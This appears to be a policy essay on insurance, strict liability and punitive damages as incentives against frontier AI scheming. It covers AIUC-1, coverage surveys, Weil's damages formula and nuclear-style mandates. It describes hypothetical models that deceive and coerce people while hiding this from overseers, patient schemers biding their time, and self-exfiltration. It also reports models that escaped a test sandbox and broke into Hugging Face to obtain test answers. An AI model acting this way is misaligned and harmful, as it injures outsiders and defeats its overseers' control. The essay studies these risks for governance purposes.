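AIUC-1 is a public standard that AIUC uses to decide whom to insure. According to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, the January 2026 version has 49 requirements: seven on data and privacy, nine on security, twelve on safety, four on reliability, fifteen on accountability and two on harm to society.

Most of the security, safety and reliability requirements concern an agent that is in use or about to be. The company must test the agent before deployment, filter its inputs, limit its tools, monitor its outputs and let people intervene. Qualified outsiders must test it at least every three months for harmful outputs, false statements and unauthorised actions. An audit accompanies the testing. BSI, the British standards body, sells one that examines a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

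These requirements could have helped in the hospital case. If the chain had restricted the model's access to critical equipment, the model might have been unable to disable it, whatever its aims. Logs and alerts could have helped staff stop the model sooner. A company can take all these precautions without knowing anything about how the developer trained the model.

Only one of the 49 requirements mentions training directly. It tells the company to explain to customers how it uses their data, including for training, which is a privacy rule. Three others come near the subject:

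- The company must check the providers of any model it builds on, but the listed topics are data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance.
- It must keep model cards (documents in which developers describe their models), data sheets and interpretability reports for its major AI systems. A model card may describe some of the training, but the requirement sets no standard for what the training should have been.
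- It must record significant changes during development and deployment, and name someone accountable for each. A developer seeking certification for its own agent might therefore have to document a change in training, though no requirement asks whether the change made scheming more likely.

The standard requires outside testers to look for deception, but lists it with offensive content, bias and bad advice, so the requirement seems to concern agents that mislead their users. The two requirements on harm to society cover people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not models that pursue their own aims.

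Suppose two developers train similar models, and only one gives up some capability to reduce the risk of scheming. A business could build an agent on either model and meet all 49 of the standard's requirements in the same way. The safer model would have an advantage under the standard only if the difference showed up in testing, and a difference in scheming may not.

AIUC's advice to regulators also focuses on deployment. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that institutions reach a "deployment-specific assurance conclusion" for risky uses of AI. The business deploying the system must first explain its purpose, controls, testing and remaining risk. This makes sense for a bank deciding whether to let an agent handle loans. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* likewise recommends certification to organisations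 that adopt or develop AI agents, especially agents that deal with customers or confidential data.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues made the most systematic survey of what the market covers. They listed 55 threats, mostly from public security catalogues, and compared them with 26 insurance items: 14 products or additions that explicitly cover AI, six ordinary kinds of policy and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

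Leung and colleagues found no applicable public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. The share covered is probably too high because they worked from public materials. A product whose website advertises cover for false statements counts as covering them, whatever its contract would pay. They acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound.

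They sort the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Position in the market | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several products explicitly cover the threat | False statements, copyright infringement, biased decisions, a gradual loss of accuracy |
| 2 | Older policies may or may not pay | Staff using AI tools without permission |
| 3 | Insurers actively exclude the threat | AI-generated designs and specifications, under some architects' and engineers' policies |
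| 4 | The threat does not fit conventional insurance | A failure at one model provider that hits thousands of businesses |

A failure of the model itself can fall into the first tier or the fourth, depending on how many businesses it hits. Several insurers advertise cover for one company's model gradually becoming less accurate. But a fault in a widely used model can harm thousands of businesses at once, and pooling policyholders does not spread the risk of these correlated losses. Leung and colleagues call this foundation model concentration and consider it the only new kind of insurability problem among their fourth-tier cases. They found no product that covers the accumulated losses across insurers' customers.

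Scheming probably belongs with the fourth tier, because a model's hidden aims would be in its weights and every customer would be using a copy of the same weights. One customer might still be able to claim for a single incident. The closest entry in the catalogue seems to be "rogue agents", and Leung and colleagues credit AIUC with covering 44 of the 55 threats, based on the cover it advertises. But an insurer may be unable to pay a thousand such claims in the same week.

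In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the threats with 3,054 documented AI incidents. Seven products covered a gradual loss of accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Incident databases miss a lot, and a slow decline in accuracy is unlikely to make the news. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers may be choosing risks they can measure over risks that are common, which would make them less likely to cover scheming.

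### What cover the frontier developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. People familiar with the policy disagree about the figure, and the actual amount may be much lower. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers, meaning that insurers were not willing to risk enough capital on them. CSIS notes that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage.

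Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who sued over its use of pirated books to train its models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is more than OpenAI's whole reported insurance policy. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. The loss came from a training choice, but the authors could point to particular books that Anthropic had copied. The hospital victim's family has nothing as concrete to point to, so the settlement gives insurers a good reason to ask about training data but much less reason to ask about methods that reduce scheming.

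Anthropic filed a prospectus for its public share offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI developed or used without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also acknowledged that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

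Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in a prospectus, because investors may sue over omissions. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy. The reference to expertise is especially relevant because more capital would let insurers pay larger claims, but they could not reward safer training without knowing how to recognise it.

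Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The policies now on the market are small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which EconoTimes puts at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. AIUC's $50 million limit equals little more than half a day of that revenue.

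OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, which is owned by the firm it insures. A captive could probably see more of the developer's training than any outsider. But its losses are the developer's losses, so it adds little to the developer's existing incentive to prevent them. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". An outside reinsurer that took on part of the captive's risk would have more reason to question the developer closely.

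A recent accident shows why ordinary AI insurance policies can miss accidents inside a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. The break-in did little lasting harm, but it happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer could have taken the precautions that AIUC-1 requires.

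Underwriters also struggle to assess the finished models. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re blamed restricted releases and benchmarks that have become too easy to show differences between the newest models. It concluded that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk." The questions OpenAI's and Anthropic's insurers asked before agreeing to cover them are not public and may have included some about training. Nothing public suggests that any insurer has changed a frontier developer's premium because of a costly training choice.

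### War, nuclear and infrastructure exclusions

Even a policy that explicitly covers AI may leave out many catastrophes, because insurers routinely exclude some kinds of very large loss.

War is the most familiar exclusion. Insurers often sell war cover separately and can withdraw it quickly, as they did for ships in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Cyberattacks have made it harder to say what counts as war. After the NotPetya attack, which several governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed on its property insurance and its insurers cited their war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusions' wording did not cover this kind of attack. By then, Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A model acting on its own aims would not obviously trigger such an exclusion, but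 an insurer could argue that the exclusion applied if a foreign government had stolen the model or tampered with it.

Liability policies also commonly exclude nuclear accidents. In the United States, a 1957 federal law created a separate scheme for reactor operators' liability. This exclusion would hardly matter unless a model sabotaged a nuclear plant.

The infrastructure exclusion is likely to matter more. Cyber policies often exclude losses from the failure of infrastructure the policyholder does not control, such as the power grid, telephone network or internet. A policy might pay if a model disabled a hospital's own computers, but pay nothing if the model shut down the region's electricity and the hospital lost power. The insurer's share of the loss can therefore shrink as the disaster grows, which gives the insurer less reason to care about preventing large disasters.

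### Deployers hold the policies

Deployers hold most of these policies, but developers make the training choices. The hospital chain's insurer can require access limits and human supervision, but neither the insurer nor the hospital can retrain the model.

The hospital could choose a different model, which gives insurers an indirect way to influence training. If AIUC charged less to insure agents built on models with safer training, the developers of those models might win customers. The check on model providers in AIUC-1 would be a natural place for questions about training, but it doesn't currently include them. Even if it did, a deployer unhappy with the answers would have few alternatives. According to CSIS, even large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have only a handful of developers to choose from.

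An insurer might also put pressure on the developer after an accident. Once it has paid a claim, it can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But the limits in the customer's contract also apply to the insurer, and OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hospital chain paid $2 million a year for the model and its insurer paid out $50 million, the insurer could recover at most $2 million under such a contract. Frontier developers promise to cover customers against some intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that these promises don't extend to death or injury. The patients' families never signed the contract and aren't bound by it, so they can sue the developer for the full loss if they can prove negligence.

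## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and a series of essays since 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Under this rule, the families in the hospital case would not have to prove negligence. Weil also wants developers to pay punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that they were risking a much larger one.

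### Precautions a court cannot judge

Negligence suits deal with only some of the ways to prevent harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs someone over. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Likewise, a court is unlikely to ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all, or waited six months for better tools to examine it. A plaintiff can more easily challenge a training method, but the hospital family had great trouble proving that a careful developer would have used a different one.

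Under strict liability, the family would not need to make that argument. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can cause great harm even when people are careful. A developer that had to pay for harm regardless of how careful it was would decide for itself which precautions were worth their cost, and it knows more about its training than any judge or regulator. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) adds that negligence pushes developers only towards well-established practices, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new ones. This matters because the four costly training choices are all recent and disputed.

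The safer training method in the earlier example would have prevented 40 of every 100 hospital disasters. In a negligence suit based on statistics alone, the developer pays nothing for those 40. Under strict liability, it pays for all 100 if it rejects the method and for 60 if it adopts it, so adopting the method cuts its expected bill by 40%.

Courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI training themselves, but they probably won't. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil believes frontier training meets this test, but concedes that judges who applied existing doctrine mechanically would probably disagree.

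A legislature could settle the matter, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill to do so. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. Developers would be strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own. The hospital case, with 200 deaths, would qualify. Illinois's SB 3444 would have excused ordinary carelessness at almost the same level of harm.

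Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers reforming negligence law to replacing it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the hospital family a great deal. But the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful, so how much the developer saved by training more safely would depend on what jurors thought of its methods.

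### Disasters too large to compensate

Strict liability stops working when the developer cannot pay, or when nobody is left to sue, as after human extinction. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. As Weil (2026) writes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed what AI companies are worth, so developers are judgment-proof against them.

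Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this size, so he wants courts to make developers pay for the risk before such a disaster happens. His standard example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. Some participants fall seriously ill and sue. The system was scheming, because it was misaligned and acted covertly, but it revealed itself over something fairly small. A more patient system might have waited for a chance to do far worse, and the developer could not have been sure beforehand which kind it had built.

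Ordinary damages would cover the participants' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

### The punitive damages formula

In its simplest form, the rule is

punitive award = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of a related compensable accident

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, like the one in the drug trial. The punitive award for each smaller accident is then $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion. The developer can expect to pay an average of $1 billion a year in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the larger loss, even though it could never compensate for that loss if it happened.

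Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a fuller version, which divides the award among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected uncompensable harm. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury risk also halve the catastrophe risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. A person whom a model deceived into joining a drug trial would therefore receive much more than a person whom it misquoted by mistake.

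If one kind of accident causes all the compensable harm, the fuller formula reduces to the simple one. For example, if that accident does $10 million of harm and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, CT is $100,000, so the plaintiffs together receive 100 times N.

Weil does not always apply the division. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* gives an example in which 100 trial participants each lose $100,000, and the jury finds that the developer ran a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages. But if the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the expected harm. For full deterrence, total punitive damages would have to be $20 billion.

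Dividing by the probability of the accident can make the award too large to pay. The $100 billion in the first example is ten times the insurance limit Weil mentions and about six times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, its expected bill would be $100 million a year, and the other nine-tenths of the risk would again cost it nothing. Weil acknowledges the problem in *Your AI Breaks It?*. With 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. (He has since looked for ways to put more money behind such losses, including catastrophe bonds, in Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).)

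### Why nobody has to inspect the training

Weil, who once campaigned for carbon taxes, explains in the AXRP interview why he doesn't want a similar tax on AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can measure emissions and charge for them. Two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, and a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. To tax the risk directly, the government would have to know how each model was likely to behave. Liability avoids this problem because developers pay only after harm happens. Weil hopes the expected damages will act as a "misalignment tax" larger than the "alignment tax", which is what a developer gives up to build a safer system.

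Suppose the developer in the first example privately adopts a safer training method that halves both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of a smaller accident. The correct award is still $100 billion, because the expected harm and the probability of the accident have both halved. The developer now expects to pay half as often, which saves it $500 million a year. The court doesn't need to know that the method exists, which is a big advantage over an insurance discount when outsiders can't observe the developer's choice.

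The result depends on the training choice lowering both chances together. The table shows the expected yearly amounts when it changes one chance, both, or neither.

| Chance that the training choice halves | Expected uncompensable harm | Punitive damages if the court is unaware of the choice | Punitive damages if the court accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
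| Both | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Catastrophe only | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Smaller accident only | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

A developer that finds a way to prevent only patient scheming saves nothing unless it can convince a court that the method works, while one that stops only small, visible failures saves $500 million a year without making the catastrophe any less likely. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil writes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the catastrophe, so the formula should depend heavily on how closely the two are linked. To measure that link, a court would need expert evidence on how different precautions affect each risk, and some of that evidence would have to come from inside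 the developer.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Weil's drug trial participants would receive 200 times theirs. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe are outside the lawsuit, and none of them has been harmed. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that would require a major change across all of tort law. (Trout wrote this as an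 independent researcher, before he joined AIUC.)

Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages would not deter enough, and that this can be necessary whether or not anyone was reckless. He also points out that some precedents allow very high ratios of punitive to actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential harm was mostly to the party that sued.

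Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his plan. He notes that the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, and that judges have not followed them. A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement. As Weil suggests, a clear statute might also ease the due process problem by warning companies in advance, but it could not remove a constitutional limit, and legislatures that change tort law nearly always make it harder to sue. Strict liability alone would be much easier to establish legally, but it does not address the largest disasters.

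### How a jury would estimate the risk

In the first example, the plaintiffs' expert might put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the developer's expert at 1 in 1,000,000. The award would be $100 billion on the first estimate and $1 billion on the second.

Weil proposes to narrow the gap by testing the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate whether it was capable of it and how likely it was to try. The jury would then ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model, given what it knew or should have known. The accident can help show what the developer should have known, but the jury must not judge the earlier decision with hindsight.

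The hardest part of setting punitive damages for scheming is estimating how likely the model was to attempt a catastrophe, and good behaviour in tests would lower the award. Weil describes the total risk estimated from such tests as a lower bound, because it omits any route to catastrophe that the evaluators haven't considered. An award based on it would be too small to deter fully.

Weil is less worried about random error. If juries overestimate the risk as often as they underestimate it, the damages a developer can expect to pay are still roughly right. Trout doubts that such unpredictable damages would lead developers to take more care, and suggests that developers might find spending on good lawyers a safer choice than spending on safety. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages according to how many danger signs from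 a set list were present in the accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks many of the items on the list would still require judgment.

Weil's broader answer is that any policy to reduce AI risk requires some estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator, after seeing how a system failed. The comparison is fair but omits how precise each estimate must be. A regulator who requires developers to keep their models' reasoning readable only needs to believe that the risk is large enough to justify the requirement. Weil's jury has to name a sum, so an error by a factor of 100 in its risk estimate carries over directly into the award.

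The estimate could also discourage research. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. Weil's test seems to have this problem, because a developer that studies scheming in its own models creates evidence of what it knew. Holding developers to what they should have known reduces the temptation to stay ignorant, but it is much harder for a plaintiff to prove what an experiment would have shown if nobody ran it.

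### Whether a scheming model gives any warning

If a scheming model does nothing wrong until it can cause a catastrophe, there will be no smaller accident beforehand to serve as a warning or lead to an award of punitive damages. Weil concedes in a reply to a reader that his framework would not work very well if developers expected such warnings to be rare.

He gives several reasons to expect such accidents. A model might aim only to finish its current task, so the prospect of being caught afterwards would not deter it. It might try to take control too early and fail, harming people along the way. It might also expect further training to change its goals, and so act before it is ready. Even if no accident happens, developers will take precautions as long as they think accidents are likely enough.

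Weil also suggests that even if one system would give no warning, a very similar one might. This seems to be his best answer, because a developer chooses a training method before knowing exactly what model will result. Suppose a method has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a clumsy schemer that gets caught and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a patient one that succeeds. Making the developer pay for the clumsy model discourages use of the method, which makes the patient model less likely too. But the argument weakens as models improve, since more capable schemers should make fewer clumsy attempts. If the two kinds became equally likely, the award for a clumsy attempt would have to equal the whole $10 trillion.

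The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outsider without causing a catastrophe. Weil argues that it involved weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures as in the gravest scenarios. The break-in is weaker evidence about scheming, since the models were apparently after a test's answers and nothing suggests that they were biding their time. Weil also lists tighter security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring as precautions that reduce both small and large losses, but none of them changes how a developer trains its models. A strictly liable developer would choose the cheapest way to prevent accidents, which may well be a better sandbox rather than a costly training choice.

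### Innovation and the cost of insurance

Dean Ball objects to making tort law the basis of AI policy. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that new technologies often flourish where the law limits liability, citing Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. He fears that lawsuits could halt the growth of the software industry. He also complains of "casino dynamics", in which a lucky few win large sums. For most commercial uses of AI agents, Ball would prefer contracts, perhaps negotiated by AI systems, that divide the risk between developer and customer. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims.

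Weil answers that strict liability slows a project only when its expected harm approaches its expected benefits, and that society should want such a project to slow down. Developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, so full liability could still make them too cautious. Weil would correct this by subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit others, not by reducing developers' liability for the harm they cause. As for the casino objection, Weil's scheme could produce enormous awards. If 100 plaintiffs shared $100 billion, each would receive $1 billion. But deterrence depends on what the developer pays, and Weil has suggested that some of the money could go to recipients other than the plaintiffs.

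Ball's alternative does little about the harm at issue here. The hospital patients had no contract with the developer, and although Ball would include terms to compensate outsiders, he accepts that his contracts would probably not cover catastrophes. He suggests handling those through technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. Ball also doubts that managers respond to remote catastrophes. That objection applies to Weil's scheme too, since a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion award is also easy to ignore. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would turn that chance into a regular premium.

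Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes a different economic objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). Many accident victims already have insurance, such as a health policy that would cover the hospital bill if an AI product injured them. Strict liability would require the seller to insure against the same bill, and customers would pay for the second policy through higher prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents when negligence is too hard to prove. But he argues that it could still leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth.

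This is a serious argument against making companies strictly liable for every injury their AI products cause. It is weaker against Weil's punitive damages, which duplicate no health insurance payment because no policy pays for a catastrophe that has not happened. Compensatory damages for smaller accidents would still duplicate some insurance payments. A legislature could reduce this duplication by limiting strict liability to accidents that suggest a risk of catastrophe, like the one in the drug trial, but courts would then have to decide which accidents qualify.

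## The case for compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

Weil wants developers to insure against enormous damages awards, but nobody sells a large enough policy. Trout would use a legal mandate to create one, Reti and Weil would sell the risk to investors, and others would have the government cover the remaining risk. Under each arrangement, a frontier developer would make regular payments for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. These payments would reward a costly training choice only if that choice reduced them.

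### When insurance makes a company more careful

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout begins with how careful a company would be without insurance. If it already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only do damage, because moral hazard lowers its care and the insurer has no mistake to correct. If it takes too little care, the insurer's inspections, conditions and research may raise it by more than moral hazard lowers it. (Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance.)

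Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer should spend $500 million a year on preventing catastrophes but spends only $200 million. Once it is insured against catastrophes, it is tempted to cut this to $150 million. If the insurer's conditions raise spending to $300 million, insurance has made the developer more careful, but if they raise it only to $180 million, the developer is less careful than it was without insurance.

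Trout thinks an insurer could correct several mistakes that frontier developers make. Each developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the results, so they all do too little. One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power, but each company would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Developers also face a "winner's curse", in which the one that races ahead fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

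The best evidence that insurers can correct such mistakes comes from pollution. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped slightly, while insurance against severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. This fits his view that insurers work harder when a single customer could cause them a very large loss. People in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. However, storage tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones to worry about, and insurers would not have such frequent incidents to learn from with scheming.

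### Two mandates

Developers that are judgment-proof or overconfident won't voluntarily buy enough catastrophe insurance, so Trout argues that the law should require it. He compares a mandate he thinks would fail with one he thinks would work.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
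| Harms | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Captive insurers | Allowed | Barred |

The broad mandate would be easy to satisfy. Several specialist insurers would compete for the new business, and since none could lose much on one policy, they would sell policies first and correct their prices as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever this was legal. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would do little to restrain them.

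No policy now on the market could satisfy the narrow mandate. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects to find no sellers much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover, if available, would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout sees this gap as an opportunity because filling it would require creating a new insurer.

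He would encourage the developers to create it themselves, as a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make existing insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool through which many insurers share a risk that none wants to cover alone. The association would cost the developers more, because a mutual returns any surplus to its members. This gives them a reason to form the mutual first.

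Either insurer would have only a handful of customers and could lose $2 billion or more on any of them. It could not safely wait for claims to show where its prices were wrong, so Trout expects it to study in advance how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it. It would also have no competitor to copy its research or undercut its prices.

Mutuals have a good record in this kind of work. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that one of the Philadelphia fire insurers that encouraged building in brick was a mutual founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752. (Dattani and Kvist are co-founders of AIUC.) But the mutual's members wanted their own houses to survive, whereas a developer is insuring against harm to strangers.

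The narrow mandate would also have to list the right catastrophes. Trout mentions infrastructure failure, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and failures that spread among many AI agents. Scheming could lead to any of these, but a policy that covered only these harms might pay nothing if a model disabled one chain of hospitals. Elsewhere he gives an example much closer to scheming, in which a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A legislature that wanted the insurer to study scheming would probably have to include that kind of accident.

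If neither insurer appeared, the mandate would effectively ban frontier training. Trout says that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory.

### Why strict liability suits an insurer better

A liability insurer can reduce what it pays by preventing harm or by helping its customers win in court. Trout reports that after cyberattacks, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer the same attack again.

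Negligence law could make this problem worse for an insurer that covers every frontier developer. Suppose the insurer funds research showing that a new training method halves the risk of scheming. Plaintiffs could cite that research against any policyholder that hadn't adopted the method, and the insurer would have to pay. Trout concludes that under negligence such an insurer would make sure all its customers met the industry's standard but would have much less interest in raising it, and might even oppose a higher one. The insurer would then have less reason to push for the costly training choices that a higher standard would require.

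Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the developer met the standard of care, so research that prevents accidents saves the insurer money. Trout thinks insurers might still raise standards under a negligence rule if the risk were very high, or if better practices made their losses more predictable.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a fuller set of rules, based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would also be exclusively liable, so the hospital victims' families could sue the developer but not the hospital chain. The company that makes the training choices would then carry the insurance, whereas deployers carry most of it today. But the chain would have less reason to restrict what the model can reach.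 Trout accepts this because he thinks developers can prevent such accidents more cheaply than deployers can, especially as models come to need less supervision.

Liability would also be capped. The cap is less of a concession to developers than it sounds, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay and Trout would set the cap well above that limit. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make anyone more careful. The insurance policy he now proposes is much smaller, with a limit of $2 billion. In a $200 billion loss, the developer would have to cover the rest from its own assets, and any part it couldn't pay would still not deter it.

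### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability. Compensation under the Act now comes in layers.

If a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage to the public, the site's private insurance pays the first $500 million. The other $9.5 billion is divided equally among all 95 reactors in the scheme, so owners pay $100 million for each reactor, whether or not it was involved in the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments retrospective premiums and puts the current maximum at about $158 million per reactor, so together they can raise about $15 billion.

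If that isn't enough, each reactor's owner may have to pay up to 5% more, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. If the pool runs out, Congress has to consider further relief, but it has not promised any particular sum.

In Europe, the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from governments jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). European taxpayers therefore pay much of what other operators would pay in the United States, and European operators have less reason to worry about each other's plants.

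The private layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool that insurers formed in response to the 1957 act. ANI's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants it covers. Their findings determine a plant's Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. An operator that corrects a fault can therefore expect a lower premium.

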